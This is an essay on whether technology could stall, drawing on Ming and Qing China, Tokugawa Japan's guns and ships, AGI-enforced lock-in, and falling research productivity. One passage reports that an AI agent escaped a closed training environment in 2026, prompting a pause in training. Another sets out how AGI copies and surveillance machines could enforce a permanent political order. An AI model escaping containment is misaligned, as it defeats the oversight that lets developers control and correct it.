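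The argument fits the Qing fairly well. Broadberry and Zhai's figures imply that farmland per person fell by almost half between 1690 and 1840. But income in 1850 was still about a third above bare subsistence, so some surplus remained. The trap explains the Ming less well. China had only about 72 million people around 1400, far fewer than in 1100, with abandoned land to resettle. If cheap labour had been the main obstacle, inventors should have turned to labour-saving machines then. Cheap labour also doesn't explain why people would neglect inventions that save land or fuel.

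### Trial and error, examinations and empire

The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1995 that premodern inventions came from farmers and craftsmen stumbling on better methods as they worked. More people make more trials, so China's large population gave it an early lead. Europe then moved to deliberate experiment guided by science, but China did not.

The mathematics of records shows why trial and error slows down. If each trial is an independent draw from the same range of possible results, the chance that trial n beats all earlier ones is 1/n. The expected number of improvements after n trials is therefore

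1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577.

The first 1,000 trials produce about 7.5 improvements, the next 1,000 about 0.7, and the 1,000 after that about 0.4. More people speed up the trials, but each improvement takes more trials to find than the last. Science changes the range of methods being tried, because people who understand why a method works can try better ones. Lin's account is therefore the only one of the four that predicts a gradual slowdown without any change in Chinese society.

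Lin blamed the lack of science on China's bureaucracy and its political and ideological unity. Ambitious men competed for government posts through an examination on classical Confucian texts, and had little to gain from mathematics or experiments. But Chinese technology flourished under the Song, who greatly expanded the examinations, so the examinations alone were not enough to stop invention. They may have done more harm later, after the Yuan made one school's commentaries the standard in the early fourteenth century. The first industrial machines also may not have owed much to science. Craftsmen with little scientific education built the early spinning machines, and Broadberry and Zhai stress how many English teenage boys were apprentices, about one in ten in the eighteenth century.

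Huang puts more weight on political uniformity. In The China Project's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), Huang distinguishes "scale", the uniformity that lets a government organize large undertakings, from "scope", differences in ideas and values, and argues that a successful society needs both. Huang thinks China had plenty of scope while rival kingdoms competed, then lost it after the Sui dynasty reunified the country in 589 and created a regular examination system.

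The dates are a problem for this argument too. Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Reframing the Needham Question* (2025) summarizes Huang's latest version, in which technology declined substantially from the late sixth century and the examinations played an important role. But for a long time the examinations were too small to have shaped how inventors thought. Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), examiners usually awarded the most prestigious degree to only twenty or thirty men a year. Unification is a more plausible cause of an early decline, but it happened at almost the same time as the examinations began, so the invention counts cannot separate their effects.

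Huang admits in the ChinaTalk interview that the Song "does present a challenge to our thesis", because it was inventive, unified and moving toward a single ideology. One possible reply is that the Song needed better weapons against powerful neighbours, the Liao and Western Xia states. Competition between states may well encourage invention, but Europe was politically divided for more than a thousand years after Rome fell before it industrialized, and India was often divided but did not industrialize.

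The Chinese state was also less oppressive in some respects than these accounts suggest. In On Humans' *The Eastern Path to Modernity*, the economic historian Debin Ma estimates that by the mid-nineteenth century a British person paid about 100 times as much tax, measured in silver, as a Chinese person. A government that collected so little could not have closely controlled what several hundred million people did in their workshops, or paid for much research or many roads.

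### Coal and colonies

Kenneth Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000) argues that the Yangzi Delta was as developed as Britain until about 1800, so China had not been falling behind for centuries. In Pomeranz's account, both regions were short of land and fuel. Britain escaped these shortages because it had coal close to its towns and ports, and because American plantations, worked by enslaved people, supplied cotton and sugar that British land could not have grown. Miners needed pumps to drain flooded pits, which gave engineers a reason to improve the steam engine. China's main coal deposits were in the north and northwest, far from the Delta.

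Newer income data have weakened the claim that incomes were equal until 1800. Pomeranz now accepts that the gap opened in the eighteenth century, according to Broadberry and Zhai. They also find that British productivity rose from the 1640s, long before steam engines or American cotton could have had much effect. Coal and colonies therefore explain how British growth continued better than they explain how it began.

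The Song iron industry is further evidence that coal alone was not enough to start an industrial revolution. Its furnaces burned coal within reach of Kaifeng, then one of the largest cities in the world, yet nobody is known to have built a steam engine there. The invasion of 1127 and the later movement of people and wealth to the south cut the industry off from its best customers. The location of coal may explain why the Delta did not industrialize in 1750, but it does not explain why the north failed to do so around 1100. War may have ended the northern attempt too early.

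None of the four accounts fits every date. Falling returns from trial and error best explain the slowdown, and land shortage explains why living standards fell under the Qing. The lack of experimental science helps explain why nothing reversed the trend. In *The Value and Prospect of the Needham Question*, Wang (2024) also favours combining explanations that historians have treated as opposites.

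### Whether China stalled

Many historians think the Needham question is the wrong one to ask. Hsia and Schäfer (2019), in *History of Science, Technology, and Medicine*, note that some researchers reject it because it asks why something did not happen. *New Perspectives on Chinese History*, a review of recent scholarship, suggests that historians can abandon Needham's approach and notes that critics can easily call it Eurocentric. The question treats industrialization as the normal result of progress, which implies that any country that did not industrialize failed.

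The income data partly support these critics. Between 1300 and 1800, income per person showed no upward trend in Italy, Spain, France, Sweden, Poland, Portugal or Germany. Only Britain and the Netherlands had sustained growth, so they are the exceptions that need explaining. Qing China also expanded between the 1690s and the 1840s, when its total output rose by about 80 percent and its population nearly tripled. Farmers planted maize and sweet potatoes from the Americas on hillsides where rice would not grow, merchants traded over long distances, and doctors had been inoculating people against smallpox since at least the sixteenth century.

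But technology can advance while incomes stagnate. Italian incomes did not rise in the seventeenth century, yet Italians improved the telescope and invented the barometer. There are few comparable Chinese devices from the period. Some of the Qing expansion came from using more land and labour, or from foreign crops. Broadberry and Zhai cite evidence that grain markets became less integrated under the Qing, and that the share of men who worked in farming stayed about the same from 1734 to 1898.

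China therefore stalled in metallurgy, machinery and the use of power, where craftsmen added little of importance from roughly 1300 until the 1860s. People kept nearly all their existing techniques, and farming, medicine and commerce continued to change. Recovery in the stalled fields came from abroad, through the foreign machinery that officials installed in new arsenals and shipyards.

### China without Europe

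Nobody can say whether China would have industrialized by itself. It showed no sign of being about to in 1840, when income had been falling for over a century. But it did have coke furnaces, powered spinning machines and a large reading public, and it had recovered several times from invasion and civil war. Europe's success doesn't show how long an isolated civilization would take to industrialize, because Europeans learned of paper and gunpowder, and probably the compass, from Asia. Without that contact, Europe might also have taken much longer.

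Five and a half centuries without an industrial revolution are too few to show whether an isolated China would have industrialized fairly soon or only after an extremely long time. If it had a 10 percent chance of industrializing in each century, it would have had a 56 percent chance of going 550 years without industrializing, but less than one chance in a billion of going 20,000 years. If the chance were 0.1 percent per century, it would have had a 99 percent chance of going 550 years without industrializing and an 82 percent chance of going 20,000. China's history is compatible with both rates, so it is weak evidence against Bostrom's claim that humanity will not remain at one level indefinitely.

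China's case counts against models in which more people always mean more invention. In 1700 China had about 138 million people and Great Britain 6.2 million. If each person had been equally likely to invent something, the Chinese would have produced 22 times as many inventions as the British. British inventors also learned from the rest of Europe, so it is fairer to compare China with Europe as a whole. But Europe had no more people than China, so a larger population cannot explain why it moved ahead.

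China's population grew faster as it became larger, as Kremer's model predicts. But income per person fell under the Qing, so some of that growth came from people living on less, not from better technology. A large population probably helped China keep its skills, as Henrich's model predicts. Explaining why invention slowed requires a model in which the number of inventions per person can change, whether because the easier discoveries run out or because people have less reason to look for new ones.

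## Stopping technology by decision: Tokugawa Japan and a worldwide halt

Rulers have sometimes deliberately given up a technology or forbidden their subjects to use it. If people could do this everywhere and for long enough, technology would plateau by choice. Writers most often cite Japan, where, in a popular account, people mastered the gun in the sixteenth century and then went back to the sword.

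### Perrin's story of the gun

Portuguese traders sheltering from a storm brought guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, according to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text. The island's lord bought two and ordered a swordsmith, Yaita Kinbei, to copy them. The guns were matchlocks, in which the trigger lowers a burning cord into the powder. Japan was then divided among warring lords, and its smiths were soon making guns in large numbers.

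Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, described what followed in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, Japanese gunsmiths improved the matchlock, for example with a waterproof cover for firing in the rain, and by 1575 guns had beaten swords in battle. The civil wars ended under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603 to 1868. In Perrin's account, the shogunate took control of gunsmiths and bought fewer guns, and after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than 200 years. Perrin argued that the samurai, the warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and that Japan could do without guns because the islands were hard to invade.

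Perrin concluded that people can reverse a technology selectively. He also thought Japan had shown that a country can be prosperous and civilized without economic growth. The historian Richard Watt, in his review *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), could not see how the episode proved that. Japan's economy in fact grew for much of the period, and its population probably rose by well over half between 1600 and 1720.

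### Guns in the villages

Japanese historians reject much of Perrin's story, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) summarizes their findings. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was unifying the country, ordered villagers to hand in their weapons. The first article of the decree listed guns, but the second mentioned only swords, and the decree's main purpose was to stop villagers from wearing swords like warriors. Other orders let villagers keep guns to shoot boar, deer and other animals that damaged crops.

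Under the Tokugawa, villagers often had more guns than the samurai. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned over 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, almost one for every two households. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, the number of guns villagers had increased by a third between 1634 and 1641, when Perrin says the Japanese were abandoning them. Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, reports estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in the whole country, or roughly one for every 150 to 200 people.

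The Shimabara Rebellion, the last major fighting in Japan for two centuries, began in 1637. After the government crushed it, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the remaining rebels in his territory. His successor gave the guns back in 1639.

Lords kept gun registers, and villages decided who could use a gun. Enomoto describes one village that refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. Villagers took guns to protests, but fired them only as signals.

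A Nippon Foundation text criticizes Japanese specialists for dismissing Perrin's book over a few minor errors. But Perrin's argument depends on the number of guns, so that point is not minor. He was right, however, that people almost stopped using guns in war and that the guns hardly improved. Most Japanese guns were still matchlocks in 1840, long after European armies had adopted flintlocks, which make their own spark. Gun design stalled for about two centuries, although gunsmiths never lost their craft.

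Peace explains this better than a dislike of guns does. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inventing the Samurai* notes that production of arms and armour in general declined after the Shimabara Rebellion. If samurai had just preferred swords, makers of traditional weapons should have prospered. The shogunate also continued to order guns, and *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) describes how they increasingly appeared away from the battlefield, including in displays of power.

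Technology unrelated to war continued to advance. Farmers adopted a comb-like thresher and bought dried fish as fertilizer. Clockmakers adapted European clocks to Japanese hours, which changed in length with the seasons. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour under general anaesthesia, four decades before surgeons in Boston publicly demonstrated ether. Kunitomo Ikkansai, from a family of gunsmiths, built air guns and, in the 1830s, reflecting telescopes good enough to observe sunspots. Gunsmiths could evidently still innovate, but they had few customers for better military guns.

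### Ships that rulers stopped building

Ocean-going ships are a clearer case of a technology that rulers stopped by decree. Japanese merchants had traded as far as Siam (now Thailand) until 1635, when the shogunate forbade its subjects to go abroad, on pain of death. It also restricted the building of large ships. Shipwrights kept building cargo ships for the coastal trade, but these were poorly suited to the open ocean.

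The Ming court in China had given up long voyages two centuries earlier. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions to Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa, some with more than 25,000 men. Historians dispute the size of the largest ships, but the fleets were far bigger than any Europeans then sent overseas. The Yongle emperor, who started the voyages, died in 1424. His successor suspended them, and a later emperor sent only one more.

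The voyages were expensive, and the court increasingly needed its money for defense against the Mongols. Many officials also disliked the voyages because eunuchs, their rivals at court, ran them. Once the government stopped ordering such fleets, shipwrights had no other customer for the largest vessels and probably lost some of the skills to build them.

Some Chinese seafaring continued after Zheng He's voyages. The Ming had banned private overseas trade in 1371, decades before he sailed, but smugglers defied the ban and the court largely relaxed it in 1567. Merchants were still sailing large junks to Southeast Asia centuries later.

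| What stopped | How long | Mechanism | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement of guns in Japan | About 200 years | Peace and tight control | Threat from foreign powers |
| Ocean-going ships in Japan | 218 years | Government ban | American warships |
| China's state voyages | More than 400 years | Court stopped paying | A modern navy built with foreign help |

### How foreign rivals ended Japan's restraint

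Foreign powers were changing Japanese policy before they threatened Japan directly. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–1842, and Japanese officials learned of the war from Dutch and Chinese traders. In 1841 Takashima Shūhan, an official from Nagasaki, demonstrated European guns and drill near the shogun's capital. In 1850 the Saga domain used a Dutch book to start building a furnace for casting iron cannon.

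The American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate had no ships that could drive him away. It lifted its ban on large ships that autumn and signed a treaty in 1854. Rival Japanese armies imported modern rifles in the 1860s, and in 1880 the national army adopted a rifle designed in Japan.

Japan thus caught up in small arms within about thirty years, largely through foreign books, instructors and imports. This fits Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, but catching up was easy mainly because foreigners had kept developing the technology.

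Before Perry arrived, Japan was a small model of a world under one government. The shogunate had ended war among more than 200 domains and, with no rivals to fear, let weapons stagnate. A similar stall under an actual world government might last much longer, because there would be no outsiders to end it.

### Four requirements for a permanent halt

Bostrom sets four requirements for explaining how humanity could choose to stop developing technology for good. The explanation must show how enough people would become unwilling to continue, how they would stop even secret research in every country, and how the policy would survive for tens of thousands of years. It also can't rely on means that would themselves transform the human condition.

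Japan met the first requirement only for technologies that few people missed. Farmers kept the guns they needed to protect their crops, and doctors and craftsmen went on inventing. The Ming court gave up voyages that cost more than it thought they were worth. Neither government tried to stop all technology, which would also mean giving up better medicine and crops, things people have much stronger reasons to want.

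Enforcement was unusually easy in Japan, an island country where villages helped police their own members. Even so, outlaws were acquiring guns illegally by the nineteenth century. A worldwide halt would have to reach people who were much harder to watch. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping the creation of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but smuggling in Ming China also shows how hard it is to prevent something profitable.

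A permanent halt would go far beyond anything rulers have achieved. Suppose Japan's restraint had an even chance of lasting the 215 years from the end of the Shimabara Rebellion to Perry's arrival. That implies a risk of ending of about 28 percent per century. A halt with an even chance of lasting 20,000 years would need a risk of about 0.35 percent per century, one-eightieth as high.

The Japanese and Ming restraints easily meet the fourth requirement, since officials enforced them with registers, inspections and punishments. Meeting all four at once is difficult because the methods most likely to make a halt worldwide and permanent are also the most likely to transform human life.

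### How AI could enforce a halt

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can, could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years or more. If they are right, AGI could meet the requirements for worldwide enforcement and permanence.

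Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how this might work if one government, company or alliance dominated the world. It would write a constitution and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. Military and police machines would obey the constitution and watch for anyone building machines that did not. The rulers would store copies of the original AGI in several places and could restart one to check that later versions, which had learned and changed, still had the same goals. The essay compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

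Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in much the same way, without either dominating the world. Each would need to verify that the other's military and police machines would comply with the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally.

Such a system would remove some of the usual reasons that policies change. Officials die and their successors have different ideas, but a stored AGI could remain exactly the same. Copies would also protect it against accidents. If each of ten storage sites had an independent 1 percent chance of destruction before anyone could replace it, the chance of losing all ten would be one in 10²⁰. A war, or a flaw shared by every copy, would be a far greater danger.

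The first rulers could start with a temporary hold on power and extend it. The Forethought essay describes a world government that can probably keep power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. It calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10 percent chance of falling in each period, and each period is twice as long as the last, it has to survive eleven periods to last 20,000 years, and its chance of doing so is 0.9¹¹, or 31 percent. If the risk were 10 percent every decade instead, the chance would be effectively zero.

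Making each period twice as long as the last still doesn't make the government permanent. With the same 10 percent risk in each period, its chance of lasting a million years is 17 percent, and the chance of survival keeps falling toward zero after that. If the risk also halved from one period to the next, the government would have an 81 percent chance of never falling. Recurrent collapse could likewise continue forever only if the chance of its ending fell fast enough from one period to the next.

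### Objections to a lasting halt through AI

Nobody yet knows how to give an AGI a constitution it will reliably enforce. In 2023, OpenAI called making superintelligence safe an open research question. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. Restarting the original AGI would also not correct a mistake the rulers made when they first trained it.

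In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that no power on Earth could stay in control forever, because it would face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. That date is speculative, and even if it is right, a halt could last far longer than the tens of thousands of years that Bostrom's test requires.

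A more serious problem is that rulers would need a motive to stop technology, even if machines could help them do it. The Forethought essay gives many examples of governments entrenching themselves, from the crusade against the Cathars in thirteenth-century France to Stalin's purges, but these governments suppressed rival beliefs and opponents, not technology in general. Rulers who want to keep power usually also want better weapons and medicine.

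The essay assumes that AGI will make technology advance explosively, and describes invention eventually slowing because people have discovered nearly everything they can. Technology would then halt near maturity, far above the human condition, so the lock-in the essay describes mostly concerns who holds power and which values they impose. A plateau in Bostrom's sense would require rulers to build AGI and then decline to use it to improve human life.

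They could try to make everyone else unwilling by controlling what people want. The Forethought essay suggests that a future dictatorship might not need surveillance, because it could design citizens who would never rebel. Bostrom's fourth requirement matters most here, because such control might itself make the society posthuman.

A less intrusive regime would be harder to classify. Suppose people farmed, worked in factories and died at about 80, as many do now, while machines more intelligent than any of them prevented new inventions. This world might meet none of Bostrom's specific criteria for a posthuman condition, but it might still qualify under the last one, which is open-ended.

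If it qualifies, Bostrom's claim holds largely by definition, because people could live much as they do today for 20,000 years. If it does not, the claim would have a counterexample. The second reading better fits the question of whether technology can stall, because human life would have stayed the same, even though machines kept it that way. AI therefore makes a very long plateau more feasible than it was for the Tokugawa, but it does not give rulers a reason to want one.

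### Slowing AI or stopping it

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

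This proposal is for conditional progress rather than a permanent halt. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Other recent calls for restraint are similar. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

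These proposals face the same difficulty with rivals as Japan did. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that does not, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and cites this as a reason for shared rules. The shogunate could restrain competing lords because it was stronger than any of them, but no authority has that power over AI companies and their governments.

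Slowing technological progress, unlike stopping it, still allows large changes over thousands of years. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that developers might limit how fast AI capability grows each year. If the limit were 1 percent a year on some measure of capability, that measure could still increase about 21,000-fold in a thousand years. A technology that is a century away at the present pace would take 10,000 years at a hundredth of that pace, which is half the 20,000-year period used above. To remain in the human condition indefinitely, humanity would have to stop progress almost completely or refuse at some point to raise the limit again.

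## Slowing research and shrinking populations in the industrial world

Technology could also level off without anyone deciding to stop it, if new ideas become harder to find while fewer people look for them. Economists have evidence that ideas are already getting harder to find, and demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking this century.

So far the industrial world has slowed down but not stalled. Output per hour in American businesses rose by about 2.8 percent a year between 1947 and 1973 and by about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, and companies introduced new techniques throughout. This slowdown happened even though research effort was growing quickly.

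### More researchers for the same growth

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so the figure also includes spending on equipment. As the blog Nintil explains, they accept that progress is continuing and ask how much research it requires.

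The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. Engineers have doubled the density of transistors on a chip about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Across the American economy, research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41, or 5 percent a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. A follow-up by Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund found similar declines among firms in China and Germany.

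The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why steady exponential growth should be the benchmark. Going from a billion transistors on a chip to two billion adds a thousand times as many as going from one million to two million, yet Bloom and colleagues treat the two steps as equal. By the number of transistors added, a chip researcher today achieves far more than one did in 1971.

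An equation helps settle how much this objection matters. Let A be the level of technology, N the number of researchers and c a constant. Technology grows at the rate

g = cN/A^b,

where b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth. If b is 1, each researcher always adds the same absolute amount to A, and if b is more than 1, each adds less and less. To keep g constant, N has to grow b times as fast as A. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, so b for chips is only about 0.2. For the whole economy it is about 3, which means that doubling A cuts the amount each researcher adds to a quarter. The objection is therefore right about chips, but for the economy research productivity has fallen by either measure.

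The figure for the economy is less certain than the one for chips. Economists measure A as the part of output that labour and capital do not account for, so A also changes with trade, regulation and the movement of workers into services. Some research makes products safer or cleaner without raising measured output. If these factors have held growth down, a b of 3 overstates how quickly ideas have become harder to find.

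### Jones's model of a shrinking population

Harder ideas do not cause a stall as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, examined what happens when it falls. In the model everyone has some chance of contributing new ideas, so N is the whole population, and it shrinks at a constant rate n from its starting size N₀:

N = N₀e^(−nt).

Putting this into the equation for growth gives

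dA/dt = cN₀e^(−nt)A^(1−b).

Multiplying both sides by bA^(b−1) turns the left side into the rate of change of A^b. The starting growth rate g₀ equals cN₀/A₀^b, so

d(A^b)/dt = b g₀A₀^b e^(−nt).

Adding up these changes from the start to time t gives

A = A₀[1 + (b g₀/n)(1 − e^(−nt))]^(1/b).

As time passes, e^(−nt) shrinks to zero and A approaches a ceiling:

A* = A₀(1 + b g₀/n)^(1/b).

The ceiling exists because a population that shrinks at a constant rate can do only a limited amount of research in total. If it shrinks by 1 percent a year, all future generations together will do as much research as today's population would do in 100 years at its current size.

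Suppose b is 3, knowledge is growing at 2 percent a year and the population is shrinking at 1 percent. The ceiling is then 7^(1/3), or about 1.91 times the starting level, so knowledge never doubles.

| Years from start | Population | Technology (start = 1) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 1.00 | 2% |
| 50 | 4.9 billion | 1.50 | 0.36% |
| 100 | 2.9 billion | 1.69 | 0.15% |
| 200 | 1.1 billion | 1.84 | 0.04% |
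| 500 | 54 million | 1.91 | 0.002% |

More than half the possible improvement comes in the first 50 years. Jones uses a starting growth rate of 1 percent and finds that income per person ends up 60 to 90 percent above its present level. Jones also says technology takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling, but these figures match a population that shrinks by half a percent a year. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, as in the rest of the example, technology gets halfway in about 49 to 73 years.

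The ceiling varies a good deal with b, as this table shows for a starting growth rate of 2 percent.

| b | Population shrinks 0.5% a year | 1% a year | 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.6 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

If population stays constant, the level of technology has no ceiling. With b at 3, eight billion people would double it in about 117 years and raise it more than tenfold in 20,000 years. Jones stresses that a small population differs from a shrinking one in this respect.

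Technology never declines in the model, so it describes a stall, not a regress. Jones mentions Kremer's view that losses like those in Tasmania matter little for the world as a whole. That is reasonable for eight billion people, but less so for the 54 million left after 500 years, who would have to maintain a vast number of specialized crafts. A is an index of productivity and doesn't measure which techniques people would have. A doubling of productivity might or might not include a treatment for ageing.

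The decline also cannot continue long enough to test Bostrom's claim. A population of eight billion shrinking by 1 percent a year would fall to a single person in about 2,300 years. Extinction would not be a counterexample, because it is one of the outcomes Bostrom expects. A lasting plateau would require the population to stop shrinking at a low level. If it settled at 80 million, a hundredth of its present size, the same equation implies that technology would take about 80,000 years to double again.

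### Birth rates and projections

A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. Jones used United Nations figures from 2019, which were 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China and 1.4 for Japan. The UN's 2024 figures were about 1.6, 1.0 and 1.2. South Korea recorded 0.75 that year. The world average was still about 2.25, mainly because of high birth rates in Africa, but more than half of all countries were below replacement. The UN projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

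Birth rates convert roughly into the n of Jones's model. If women give birth at 30 on average and have F children each, every generation is F/2.1 times as large as the last, and

n = ln(2.1/F)/30.

A world with the American fertility rate of 1.6 births per woman would eventually shrink by 0.9 percent a year, close to the rate in the example. With China's rate of 1.0, it would shrink by 2.5 percent a year.

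In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that the world's population will probably fall about as quickly as it rose, and that nothing will automatically stop it at a comfortable size. They point out that no country where lifetime births per woman fell below 1.9 has since returned to replacement. They also think people benefit from living among many others, because new ideas spread to everyone and because many products have fixed costs. A company will develop a drug for a rare disease only if enough people have it. A smaller population would therefore have fewer inventors and fewer customers for each invention. Wheel-made pottery disappeared from Britain because it had too few customers.

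On his blog, Robin Hanson writes that he expects falling populations to shrink the world economy and nearly halt innovation for several centuries, unless human-level AI arrives first. He thinks the pause would end only when groups that still have large families, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, had grown large enough to replace the rest of the population.

MacAskill considers a wider range of durations in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). A stagnation would end if just one society began to grow again, which becomes less likely if the whole world shares one culture. He notes that if a stagnation has a 90 percent chance of lasting about two centuries and a 10 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length is over a thousand years. Almost all of that average comes from the 10 percent chance, for which there is no historical estimate, but the example shows why a long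 stagnation deserves attention even if a short one is more likely. He also worries that during a stagnation humanity might be stuck with technology that could destroy it, without the more advanced technology needed to protect itself.

### Large families, policy and new researchers

Hanson's mechanism for recovery is plausible in theory. North America has about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would number eight billion in under 300 years. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox communities in Israel, where women have had more than seven children each in recent decades, and calls such groups an important consideration that the model leaves out.

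Few groups have kept high birth rates once they grew richer and better connected. Women in Quebec had about four children each in the late 1950s and fewer than two by the early 1970s, after the Catholic Church lost much of its influence there. The Amish may resist this change because they stay apart from modern life, but that separation would also limit their contribution to research. They usually end school at about 14 and restrict the technology they use, so a world they had repopulated could have plenty of people but few scientists. If they began to study science in large numbers, they might also begin to have smaller families.

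Governments have had little success in raising birth rates for long. Romania banned most abortions in 1966, and births per woman almost doubled to 3.7 the next year, but fell back to about two by the early 1980s. The ban also caused thousands of women to die from illegal abortions. Payments to parents and cheap childcare have usually had modest effects. Policy could still change a great deal over several centuries, since no government has faced a population shrinking for that long. In a version of Jones's model where people choose how many children to have, even an ideal government can end up in permanent decline if it acts too late.

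One reply is that more people could do research, since only about one person in a thousand now works as a researcher. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* describes Jones asking how many talented inventors the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers. But it also gives his estimate that 1.7 percentage points of America's 2 percent annual growth came from temporary sources, including more schooling and a rising share of workers in research, neither of which can increase forever.

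In the example above, ten times as many researchers would raise the starting growth rate to 20 percent and the ceiling from 1.9 to 3.9. Twice as many would raise the ceiling only to 2.4. Recruiting more researchers would delay a stall by generations and give a society more time to raise its birth rate, but a shrinking population would still reach a ceiling.

### Research without people

AI removes the ceiling if it can replace human researchers, because N then includes AI systems, whose number can grow while the human population falls. When N grows at a steady rate, technology grows at about 1/b of that rate. If b is 3, N has to grow by 6 percent a year to sustain 2 percent growth in technology. If the effective number of AI researchers doubled every year, technology would eventually improve by about 26 percent a year.

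Whether AI replaces researchers or only helps them makes a great difference. Suppose AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, but each discovery still needs some human work that nothing else can do. Progress would be much faster at first, but N would still be the number of people, and the ceiling would be 3.9, the same as with ten times as many human researchers.

Mathematics is the field where AI has come closest to replacing people. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered million-dollar prizes. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If an agent did as much in an hour as a person does, that would equal about 440 years of one person's full-time work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his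 unpublished work, which was also done with AI. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that another OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified that proof. People had worked on both problems for generations, so AI can find at least some ideas that have become very hard for people to find.

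Computers can check a proof, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested them on a broader range of work. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

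Models did worse at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave AI agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human researchers' gain. The experiment compared the agents' work with only one human invention, so the percentage could be quite different for another.

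The time horizons need careful interpretation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Work inside companies is also messier than test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's results with internal data, including figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed.

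### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

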